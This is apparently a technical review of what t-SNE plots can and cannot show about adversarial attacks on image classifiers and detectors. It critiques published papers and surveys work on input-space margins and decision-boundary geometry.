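Bergam and colleagues proved that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data is clustered. They measured clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. They showed how to turn any dataset with a positive score into another with a score arbitrarily close to 0 and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

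The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged. Suppose there are two large groups of images, and every distance is 1 within a group and 3 between groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. With σ at 1, t-SNE gives an image in the same group e⁴, or about 55, times the probability of an image in the other group.

Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 and 9 into 101 and 109. Every term in the formula for p(j|i) shrinks by the same factor, exp(−100/2σ²), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The ratio of the two probabilities is still 55, because it depends only on the difference of 8. The factor cancels for every σ, so the perplexity search finds the same widths, and gradient descent from the same start produces the same plot. But the distances are now 10.05 and 10.44, so their ratio falls from 3 to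 about 1.04, and the silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.04.

The plots of the two datasets are identical, but the margins differ relative to the spacing of the images. The extra distance in the second dataset lies in directions unrelated to the split between the groups, so a flat boundary halfway between them stays about 1.4 units from every image in both datasets. In the first dataset, that is further than an image's nearest neighbour. In the second, it is about a seventh of the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a change much smaller than the spacing of the images is enough to move an image across the boundary.

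An exact copy of this kind generally needs n − 1 dimensions for n images, so the theorem does not strictly cover 10,000 test images in a 256-dimensional feature space. A looser version seems to hold in practice. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As dimensions increased, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the plots looked much the same.

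Many users first reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. PCA also breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

### Small changes, single points and outliers

Nearly identical data can also give very different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all one unit apart, and chose slight changes to the distances. The resulting datasets had squared distances that matched to within 1%, but t-SNE arranged their points very differently. They also proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce for n points can come from two datasets that are arbitrarily similar.

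These datasets are extreme because all their points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues argue that much high-dimensional data is close to this. A good classifier's features may be different, because training pushes the classes apart. Comparing distances within classes to distances between them would test this.

Another experiment sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. Adding one point at the average of all the others broke up the clusters on the plot. The same happened with 5,000 points. When many points are all about one unit apart, their average is about 0.71 units from each of them, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. t-SNE then assigns it probability that would otherwise go to the real neighbours. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

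With real data, it took more than one added point to disrupt the plot. In a plot of 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers, adding 220 such points roughly halved the silhouette score. Adding 1,100 remote outliers did not harm the clusters.

The outliers do no harm because t-SNE draws them close to other points. Even a remote image has neighbour probabilities that add up to one, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, the gap between an outlier and the rest of a plot can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, they seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart. If an attack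 pushes features far away from every natural image, a t-SNE plot may show them at the edge of an ordinary cluster, or even inside one.

### What a plot can still show

t-SNE has guarantees in its favour. Arora and colleagues in 2018, and Linderman and Steinerberger in 2019, proved that when the data contain sufficiently well-separated round clusters, t-SNE shows them. The invariance also does less damage than it may seem to. Adding a constant to every squared distance keeps the order of every image's neighbours, so the nearest stays nearest. It may even help, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, by filtering out noise spread across many dimensions.

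t-SNE has also worked well on labelled data. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 MNIST digits with a variant of the method, without using the labels to place them. A classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% on the plot, compared with 5.75% on the original pixels.

These results guarantee that, under certain conditions, well-separated clusters in the data produce separate islands in the plot. But a reader can't conclude from separate islands that the clusters are well separated, because barely separated clusters can produce them too. Real datasets also don't always meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, which found well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to show as clusters even after reasonable tuning.

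A different algorithm would not remove every problem. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. They proved that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, this number grows at least in proportion to log n, so it exceeds two or three once n is large enough.

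A two-dimensional plot cannot always preserve which images are neighbours in feature space. If points count as neighbours when they are within a fixed distance of each other, a point on a plane can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. In a 256-dimensional feature space, it can have at least 512, one in each direction along each axis. If an image has 30 such neighbours, the plot has to misplace some of them.

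Their theorem is weaker for datasets of ordinary size. When each image has only a few neighbours, as in most t-SNE plots, the required dimension grows more slowly. With 10,000 images and 30 neighbours each, their formula requires only about 1.6 dimensions, so it does not rule out a faithful two-dimensional plot. They also note that their result does not contradict the guarantees for clusters, because it concerns each image's local neighbours, while the guarantees concern the overall grouping.

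### Tools that do draw boundaries

To draw a boundary, a tool has to run the classifier at points where there are no images. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) projects the images onto a plane, lays a fine grid over it, turns each grid point back into an artificial image, and colours the point according to the label the network gives that image.

DeepView projects images using UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, with a special distance. This distance combines the ordinary distance between two images with the total change in the network's output along the straight line between them. Two similar photographs on opposite sides of a boundary therefore count as further apart, which makes the plot match the classifier better. For 300 CIFAR-10 images, the five nearest points on the plot predicted the network's label 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used ordinary pixel distances.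 But the special distance also partly produces the separation between clusters on the plot, so separate clusters are not independent evidence that the classes lie apart.

Mapping positions on the plane back to images is less reliable. The artificial image got the same label as the original 99.5% of the time at positions used to fit the mapping, but only 83.3% of the time at other positions. Most of the drawn boundaries run through empty areas, where the mapping was not fitted.

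Other decision boundary maps work in a similar way, and their quality varies with the data. *ShapDBM* (2026) compares maps made from the data itself with maps made from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The Shapley maps were much better on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but both kinds did badly on four CIFAR classes. Only 19% and 16% of the images that the network classified as airplanes fell in the maps' airplane zones, and the ship zone was too large in both.

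Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, estimated how many dimensions decision maps cover and found that they always show something like a surface, whatever the method and however many dimensions the data have. For CIFAR-10, that surface lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The map shows only where class boundaries cross the surface, so it can miss the boundary nearest to an image, which an attack could reach by leaving the surface.

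An exact slice avoids the projection. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) start from one image x, choose two perpendicular directions u and v, and run the network on x + au + bv for many values of a and b. Every label and distance in the resulting picture is correct. They use an attack to choose the directions, so the slice contains boundary points close to the image, and they use slices like these to measure how far away the boundaries are. But a slice covers only two of 3,072 directions and almost never contains a second real image, so it can't show how a whole class is arranged.

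The same idea works in feature space, where it takes less compute because only the final layer has to run. The boundaries there are flat, so each appears in the slice as a straight line. However, some points in the slice don't correspond to any image that exists.

### Checks for a plot of attacked features

Clean and attacked images have to go into a single run of t-SNE, because positions from separate runs cannot be compared. Each point's position depends on all the others, so the method has no fixed formula for placing a new point, and a plot can be rotated or reflected without changing the KL divergence. In a joint run, however, the attacked images become neighbours of the clean ones and can rearrange them, as the single added point did in the Gaussian experiment. Plotting the clean images alone as well shows whether this has happened.

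A pattern that appears at only one perplexity or from one random seed is poor evidence about where attacked images lie. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a knotted loop of points at perplexity 2. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same shape. They also ran t-SNE on 500 points of random noise, and at perplexity 2 the plot seemed to contain clear clusters.

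Van der Maaten and Hinton note that choosing the best-looking map from several runs is not a serious problem when the aim is to explore the data. The problem becomes serious when the plot is used as evidence for a claim, and then the other runs belong in the paper too.

Each point should show both its true label and its predicted label. If colour shows only the true class, an attacked cat image among the dogs looks the same as a clean cat image that t-SNE has misplaced. If it shows only the predicted class, the reader cannot tell which class an attacked image came from. Schulz and colleagues show both by colouring each point by its true class and adding a cross in the colour of the predicted class when the two differ.

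The distance to a boundary, or margin, has to be measured in the original space. For a feature vector, the logits and the final layer's weights are enough to calculate it. For pixels, a minimal-norm attack gives an upper bound. Colouring the points by these margins shows whether the images at the edge of a cluster are the ones near a boundary. If low-margin images appear throughout the cluster, being at its edge on the plot doesn't identify the images an attack can move most easily.

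## What published t-SNE plots of attacked features show

Published t-SNE plots of attacked features are reasonable evidence of which classes are neighbours and whether an attack mixes images from different classes. They can't establish that an image lies near a boundary, that it is easy to attack, or that a defence works for a particular reason, though researchers often use them to support such claims. Many of the papers also contain counts or measurements that readers can compare with the plots.

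### Cats beside dogs

Hou and colleagues plotted the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, none of them attacked, from an ordinarily trained network. Cats and dogs appear next to each other in the plot. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the two classes similarly, and they hypothesise that this similarity explains why untargeted attacks produce some wrong labels much more often than others.

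In a separate test, they attacked images with 20 steps of PGD and counted the resulting labels. In the main text, they report that "almost half" of the dogs were labeled as cats and "over 40%" of the cats were labeled as dogs. The figure caption gives "over 40%" for dogs labeled as cats, so they may have swapped the two shares there. Both descriptions fit a share between 40% and 50%, which is about four times the 11% that each class would get if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine.

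The plot supports the claim that cats and dogs are neighbours in feature space. In its caption, Hou and colleagues also state that distances between classes are much smaller for similar pairs, which is less secure because t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters. The plot also can't connect neighbours to wrong labels, since it shows only clean images. The counts agree with it for cats and dogs, but that is the pair most people would have guessed. A better test would measure how close all 45 pairs of classes are in the original features and check whether the closer pairs exchange more labels. (Their Lemma 1 is a separate argument for the connection.)

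Hou and colleagues then trained a network to avoid these mistakes, using a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to the classes most similar to the correct one according to the network. Afterward, the same attack caused the network to classify 30.6% of dogs as cats.

This is an improvement, but the dogs that are still misclassified may be labeled as cats at least as often as before. PGD makes an ordinary network misclassify nearly every image, so before retraining, 40% to 50% of misclassified dogs were labeled as cats. The retrained network classified 58.3% of all attacked images correctly. If dogs were typical, it misclassified about 42% of them and labeled nearly three quarters of those as cats. Dogs are probably harder to classify than average, but the share of misclassified dogs labeled as cats fell only if the network misclassified more than about 60% of attacked dogs.

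The comparison also leaves out plain adversarial training, which by itself would probably have lowered the count of dogs labelled as cats. Plain adversarial training gave 46.7% accuracy under this attack on the same kind of network. In another set of runs, removing the extra weighting from Hou and colleagues' method lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 54.6%. The weighting evidently helps, but these figures don't show how much of the fall in that count comes from it.

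### Clusters with mixed labels

*Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) plots features from a ResNet-18 for five CIFAR-10 classes, using 500 clean images per class and a PGD-attacked version of each. For the ordinary network, the clean images form five clear clusters and the attacked ones form ten. The paper's explanation is that the network cannot extract the right features from attacked images and therefore misclassifies them.

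The plot shows that the attacked images no longer group by true class. The ten clusters could mean that images from the five classes spread over all ten CIFAR-10 labels, or that each class split in two. Colouring the points by predicted label would show which happened. The explanation adds little, because the final layer stays the same during an attack, so any attack that changes the label must also change the features.

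In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) looked for the layer at which clean and attacked images separate in two CIFAR-10 networks: WRN-28-10, designed by hand, and DENSER, produced by an evolutionary search. In each run they took 5,000 test images and attacked those the network classified correctly. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it reduced accuracy almost to zero. Each full plot includes both clean and attacked images, for a total of nearly 10,000 points.

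In the first layers, almost every attacked image lies very close to its clean original, but by the last layer hardly any do. The clean images cluster by class, while the attacked images form clusters that mix several true classes. This last layer consists of the ten logits, so the plot does not show penultimate-layer features. Its colours represent only true labels, so a reader can't tell whether each mixed cluster corresponds to one wrong label.

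Valentim and colleagues also scored each layer by the share of attacked images that overlap with their originals. An attacked image counts as overlapping if it is closer to its original than the nearest clean image of another class is. The score is close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 at the end.

Valentim and colleagues measured these distances on the t-SNE plot. The plot's distortion probably biases the test against their result, so it is a less serious weakness here than it would normally be. Classes usually overlap in early layers, so the nearest image of another class is close and the test is hard to pass. In the last layer the classes are well separated and the test is easier, yet the score still fell. They also cite a 2022 study by Cianfarani and colleagues, who compared clean and attacked representations with similarity measures and found the same pattern in undefended networks.

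The conclusion that the differences "emerge early on" is harder to accept. In WRN-28-10, the largest drops came in the last of three groups of layers. For attacks with a limited L2 norm, the score fell below 0.4 at the 23rd of 28 convolutions and stayed there. In DENSER, that happened only at the last of ten convolutions.

One result also suggests that a network can score low in one layer without losing the information that matches each attacked image to its original. When the attack limited the largest change to any pixel, DENSER's score dropped sharply at an early convolution, then returned to nearly 1 a few layers later. The later layers use only what the earlier ones pass on, so this information must have survived. Valentim and colleagues used a single trained copy of each network, and they report that their attempts to retrain the models and reproduce the WRN-28-10 results failed.

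### A tidy plot with many errors

Researchers also use t-SNE to show that a defence works. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares five versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It plots each version's features for clean images and for images attacked with FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

The paper introducing CADA reports that attacked images cluster with the wrong classes in the ordinary network. In its plots for three earlier defences, the classes overlap heavily. CADA trains the network to produce similar features for clean and attacked images, and the paper describes the separation between the classes under CADA as "almost perfect".

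The reported accuracy is much worse than the plots suggest. CADA classified 71.6% of the images correctly under PGD, so it mislabelled more than a quarter of them. If the colours show true classes, many of those mislabelled images should appear in the wrong cluster. Overlapping dots may hide some of them, and t-SNE may have placed others among clear cases.

The plots agree with the rough order of the accuracies. Under PGD, the ordinary network classified 7.3% of images correctly, the three earlier defences 49.0% to 54.9%, and CADA the most. But a reader who saw only the plots would badly overestimate CADA's accuracy.

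The attack may also have been weak. BIM reduced the accuracy of plain adversarial training to 33.2%, while PGD reduced it only to 49.0%. PGD's random start alone should not make such a difference, so PGD probably missed many perturbations that would have worked. A stronger attack could make the plots of all the defended networks less tidy.

### Distances and boundaries that the plots don't contain

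Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks*, give contradictory descriptions of a figure showing features from the last fully connected layer of a small MNIST network, for clean images and for three attacks. They first write that the attacks break up the classes and reduce the distance between them. In the next sentence, they write that the attacks fool the model "by increasing the distance between classes". A few paragraphs later, they again describe the distance as smaller.

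They probably meant that attacks increase the distance within classes. Elsewhere in the paper, they measured the distances within and between classes on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and reported that attacks scattered the images of each class and brought different classes closer together. But these measurements used DeepFool and an attack that reduces contrast, neither of which appears in the plot. Their printed formula for the distance within classes also subtracts a distance from 1, so a higher value would mean a tighter class, but they interpreted higher values as more scatter.

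Chen and colleagues measured the distance between classes as the distance between their centres, grouping attacked images by their true class. When an attack scatters cat images among several other classes, the centre of the cat class moves towards the middle of feature space. If the same happens to every class, all the centres move closer together, even if each attacked image lies deep inside a wrong class. A smaller distance between centres is therefore poor evidence about how far images are from a boundary, although it is good evidence that the classes have mixed.

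The plot alone supports only the claim that the attacks broke up the clusters. This is expected, because all three attacks succeeded on more than 99.8% of images.

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) presents t-SNE plots as diagrams of decision boundaries. Purification uses a generative model to remove an attacker's perturbation before classification. The plots show attacked and purified versions of a single image, and a Voronoi diagram assigns every location in the plane to its nearest plotted point. An area is blue if the classifier labels that version of the image correctly and red if it does not.

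The lines between blue and red run halfway between neighbouring dots. Nobody ran the classifier at points between the dots, and another run of t-SNE could move the lines without any change to the classifier. Morimoto and colleagues use a similar substitute, drawing correctly classified clean images as large circles to represent class regions. Unlike the slices by Paiton and colleagues, neither picture shows a true boundary.

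The purification paper also concludes that attacked features lie far from natural ones and move towards them as purification proceeds. The movement is plausible if natural images gradually become the nearest neighbours of the attacked ones, because t-SNE tends to preserve nearest neighbours. Showing that the attacked features lie far from the natural ones requires measuring the distance in the original feature space.

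### Detectors with a single boundary

A detector with only two output classes has one boundary, so an attack can reach only one wrong class. This also makes it easier to compare a plot with the detector's score.

*Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), a thesis, uses t-SNE to plot features from the last hidden layer of systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. It plots 10,000 harmless samples, 10,000 attacked samples and the malicious originals of the attacked ones. The height of each point shows the detector's confidence that the sample is harmless. The attacked samples lie closer to the harmless cluster than their originals do, and those with higher confidence scores are generally closer still.

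The height makes this plot much more informative because it shows which side of the boundary each sample is on, so t-SNE only has to show which samples are neighbours. If a detector uses softmax over two classes and gives "harmless" a probability p, the difference between its two logits is log(p / (1 − p)). A sample at 50% is exactly on the boundary, and one at 90% has a logit margin of 2.2.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, attacked the pedestrian detector YOLO-v5n with patterned clothing. They collected 525 images of people wearing the pattern and 525 clean images, took the features just before the final detection stage, reduced them with PCA and plotted them with t-SNE. The two groups partly overlap, but the attacked points are shifted. In two of the six areas the paper enlarges, the clean and attacked points nearly coincide, and in the other four they are clearly separate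 within the same scene.

The detector reports a person when its confidence is above 50%. For 392 of the 525 attacked images, or about 75%, the confidence fell below this threshold. The average confidence fell from 84.3% on clean images to 39.4% on attacked ones.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the pattern shifts the features in a consistent direction and suppresses the features that identify a person. The plot supports only the weaker claim that the pattern often changes which images are neighbours. A direction on a t-SNE plot has no fixed meaning in feature space, so points that move the same way on the plot may have moved differently in the original features.

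The plot also cannot show that the pattern suppressed anything. The pattern is large and visible, unlike the small pixel changes in most attacks, so a harmless but equally bold pattern might have separated the two groups too. Photographs of people in ordinary patterned clothes would have tested this.

The detector still found a person in 133 attacked images, but the plot doesn't distinguish them from the other attacked images. Marking them separately would allow another test. If most of them were in the areas where the clean and attacked groups overlap, larger changes in the features would go with failed detections. If they were spread evenly, the visible shift would have little to do with whether the attack worked.

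*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) plots real and fake images for two detectors, CNN-F and Resynthesis, and compares each original detector with a version that also uses statistics about the frequencies in an image. The paper doesn't give the number of points. The attacked fakes come from an image generator that attackers had adjusted to fool a substitute detector. They are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they weren't made by slightly changing an existing image.

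In the plot for the original CNN-F, many fakes are scattered among the real images. With the added statistics, most fakes form a separate cluster. The worst attack reduced recall, the share of fakes caught, by 70.9% for the original CNN-F and by 15.0% for the version with the added statistics. The reductions for Resynthesis were 74.0% and 24.9%.

Shahjahan and colleagues argue that the mixing directly causes the missed fakes, because no boundary can separate mixed points. Their argument would hold if the points were mixed in the original features, but t-SNE can also draw remote outliers among ordinary points. Some of the scattered fakes may lie far from every real image, in a part of feature space that the detector labels "real". Measuring each fake's distance to its nearest real images would distinguish the two explanations.

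A clear separation in a t-SNE plot also applies only to the attack plotted. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues made fakes that imitated one of the new frequency statistics, and these reduced the recall of an improved version of a third detector by about 30%.

### Marking the images that fall

None of the t-SNE plots above marks clean points by the outcome of an attack, so none shows which clean images are easiest to attack. On an ordinary network with the usual budget of 8 levels, such marks would be almost useless, because nearly every attack succeeds. An experimenter would have to shrink the budget until a good share of the attacks failed, or colour each point by its input-space margin.

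The closest match is a figure in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). It shows a network's outputs for clean images from two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes, with each image shaded by the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. The images that needed few steps are closer to the boundary between the two classes. Zhang and colleagues use this to justify a training method that gives such images more weight.

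The figure supports the link between ease of attack and closeness to a boundary better than any of the t-SNE plots, but only for two classes. Some of the link also follows from the measure itself, because the logit margin is calculated from the network's outputs, and PGD should generally need fewer steps to reverse a small margin than a large one.

The number of steps an attack needs to fool the network can also be a misleading measure of an image's robustness. Liu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give an example in which PGD got stuck and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, which would rank the image among the safest in the dataset. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the network on the 15th step.

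This weakness seems to affect the training method too. In Hou and colleagues' tests, a network trained with Zhang and colleagues' weighting was more accurate than one trained with plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD (54.9% versus 46.7%), but less accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks (35.9% versus 46.9%).

More recent work groups clean images by whether attacks on them succeed, but doesn't plot their features. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, report that images with small objects or weak texture are easier to attack, which they attribute to such images lying closer to a decision boundary. They illustrate this explanation with a schematic drawing and do not measure the distance.

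Even a plot of a network's outputs may be a poor guide to which images are easy to attack. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) describes a separate network trained to predict this, which did better than measures based on the classifier's uncertainty. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to a boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' figure, an image's position depends on the same outputs used to calculate these uncertainty measures.

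## Which clean images are easiest to push across

The easiest images to attack are, by definition, those with the smallest input-space margins. Measuring these margins means attacking every image, which takes many passes through the network and gives only an upper bound on each margin, because a better attack might find a smaller change. A score that the network already produces for the clean image, such as the logit margin or the probability of the top class, would take far less computation. How well such scores identify the easiest images depends heavily on how the network was trained.

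### Ranking images by their logits

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin in 2024. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input-space margin. In such a network, an image with a smaller logit margin than another also needs a smaller change to its pixels to cross the class boundary.

They proved that a cutoff on the logit margin can separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every budget exactly when the logit margin and the input-space margin rank all images in the same order. Suppose flipping two images takes changes of 3 and 5 levels (their input-space margins), but their logit margins are 2 and 1. With a budget of 4 levels, an attacker can flip only the first, but any cutoff high enough to flag the first also flags the second. If the two orders agree, the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest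 input-space margin works as the cutoff. The two margins don't have to be proportional.

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure the agreement. It is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They examined 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To estimate input-space margins, they ran a minimal-norm attack called FAB on all 10,000 test images, with no limit on the size of the change. As a check, they compared each network's accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that it classified correctly and that had margins above 8 levels. These figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

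The correlations between the two margins reached 0.86. For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, they lay between 0.68 and 0.82, so roughly 84% to 91% of image pairs had the same order under both margins. In these networks, a cutoff that flagged 95% of the images vulnerable to an 8-level change also flagged 13% to 33% of the robust ones.

The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. A cutoff that caught 95% of their vulnerable images also flagged about 83% of the robust ones, which is not much better than the 95% that a random score would flag.

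Poor robustness does not explain the two exceptions, since the network with a correlation of 0.43 classified 63.9% of images correctly under attack, the third-best result of the 19. The final layer is not the main cause either. Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin, which accounts for the differences between weight vectors, and the lowest correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly in the earlier layers, which turn pixel changes into feature changes.

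Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesise that a network is margin-consistent when these layers stretch distances to the boundary by about the same factor for every image. Their measurements fit this idea. Images with larger input-space margins also had features further from those of their nearest adversarial example, and this feature distance correlated with the logit margin.

Both exceptions are networks trained with methods designed to enlarge input-space margins directly. Such training might widen the margin in pixels without a matching increase in the gap between logits. But a third network, trained with one of these methods against L2 changes, had a correlation of 0.66, so the training method alone doesn't fully explain the exceptions.

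The features still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input-space margin from the features, using 5,000 training images. Its predictions raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. The share of robust images flagged by mistake fell from about 83% to 51% in one network and 33% in the other.

### When every image falls

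All of these networks were adversarially trained. Against an ordinary network, an attack with a budget of 8 levels succeeds on nearly every image, so a detector that called every image vulnerable would almost always be right. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore warn that input-space margins may not be meaningful for networks with no accuracy under attack. The margins of such a network still differ from image to image and predict how small a change is enough to change the predicted class, but they don't predict whether an attack at the usual budget will succeed.

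Paiton and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 networks using 100 test images, ten from each class, that every network classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest L2 change that changed the predicted label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

The table shows how many of the 100 images each network misclassified after a change of a given size. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, along the first and tenth directions found. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

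| L2 change | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, an L2 change of 0.1 is enough to push about half the images across the boundary, and 0.25 is enough for nearly all of them. An L-infinity budget of 8 levels allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, far more than is needed for any of these images.

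For the adversarially trained network, by contrast, it makes sense to ask which images are easier to push across. Its training used changes of up to 0.5, and at that size the search pushes 28 of the 100 images into another class, while the other 72 survive. The search also seems to have been strong. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, 90.83%, which is probably the same model. According to their figures, about 76% of the images it classifies correctly survive an attack of size 0.5. With only 100 images, the difference between 76% and 72% could easily be chance.

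### How much boundary lies near an image

The tenth-direction columns show that, at a distance of 0.25, the ordinary network has a boundary in at least ten perpendicular directions around 89 of the 100 images. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because once the first direction points straight at the boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. So either the boundary bends around the image or the boundaries of several classes lie close by.

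The distance grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. In the ordinary network, the changes were still too small to notice at the 50th direction. In the adversarially trained one, they became visible at about the 20th.

The perpendicular directions are only a sample of the space they span, so Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of them. The distance to the boundary again increased smoothly with the number of dimensions. With ordinary training, the boundary was sometimes much further away between two directions than along either of them. The distances varied less for the adversarially trained network. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points, and they agree with the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues found along a single direction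 in 2014.

The averages describe only part of each space because they include only boundary points that were valid images, with every colour value between 0 and 1. These covered as little as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Some of the missing boundary points may be far away, but others may be close, because an image with fully black or white pixels can't change in some directions without becoming invalid.

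The directions need to be truly perpendicular. Earlier studies chose perpendicular directions but then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Their own search stays within the valid range from the start.

They also measured curvature, using 50 images and the first ten directions for each. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at angles and has no useful curvature at the joins, so they trained versions of the networks with ELU, a smooth alternative. They counted curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvature, in different directions.

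Near the ordinary network's images, the boundary's average curvature tended to be negative. One reason may be that only positive curvature is limited at the boundary point nearest to an image. If the boundary bent in more tightly there than a sphere centred on the image, another boundary point would be nearer.

Class boundaries curved more in the directions found by the attack than in random ones. They also curved more between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training flattened both kinds of boundary. The flattening was harder to see in random directions, so a study that sampled only those would underestimate it.

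Earlier estimates of curvature may need rechecking. Paiton and colleagues tested two published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is one divided by the radius. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the curvature is 0.1 in every direction, one of the formulas was off by about 150,000 on average. Their own method was accurate to many decimal places. They acknowledge that the older formulas may have been correct in the particular cases studied in the original papers.

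The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of network did. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet had boundaries at similar distances. After adversarial training, the larger network's boundaries were further away than the smaller one's, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues used one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. They repeated the distance measurements on MNIST with five copies of each network and found little variation between copies.

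MNIST images were harder to surround with adversarial examples than CIFAR-10 images. The search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for more than 95% of MNIST images, but at least 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Most MNIST pixels are close to fully black or white, which leaves the attacker less room to change them.

### More kinds of wrong answer nearby

Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class each of the 50 directions led to. They measured how varied these classes were using entropy, which is higher when the wrong labels are spread more evenly over more classes. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised entropy for eight of the ten classes. The largest increase was for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, followed by cats, from 1.56 to 1.97. Entropy fell for birds, from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ships, from 1.74 to 1.39.

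Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the nearby classes more diverse and less closely related to the right one. The evidence from the larger network is weaker, since its entropy rose for only six classes and fell for cats from 1.53 to 1.41. Each figure is based on ten images, so the results for single classes could easily change with a different sample. The overall increase in the smaller network is more convincing than the result for any single class.

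How easily an attacker can flip an image depends on how many directions lead to a nearby boundary, as well as on the distance to the nearest one. Two images can have the same input-space margin while one has a nearby boundary in a few directions and the other in dozens. An attack that searches well will flip both at the same perturbation budget, but a cruder method, such as random noise, is more likely to flip the second.

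### Images that noise can flip

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues used noise to sort images. They kept the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to two vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together.

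They then changed the images without using gradients. Two tests added different kinds of random noise, and a third added the same value to every pixel, which they call a change in contrast although it mainly alters brightness. No colour value could change by more than 38 levels out of 255. For 9,615 of the images, or 51%, at least one network changed its label.

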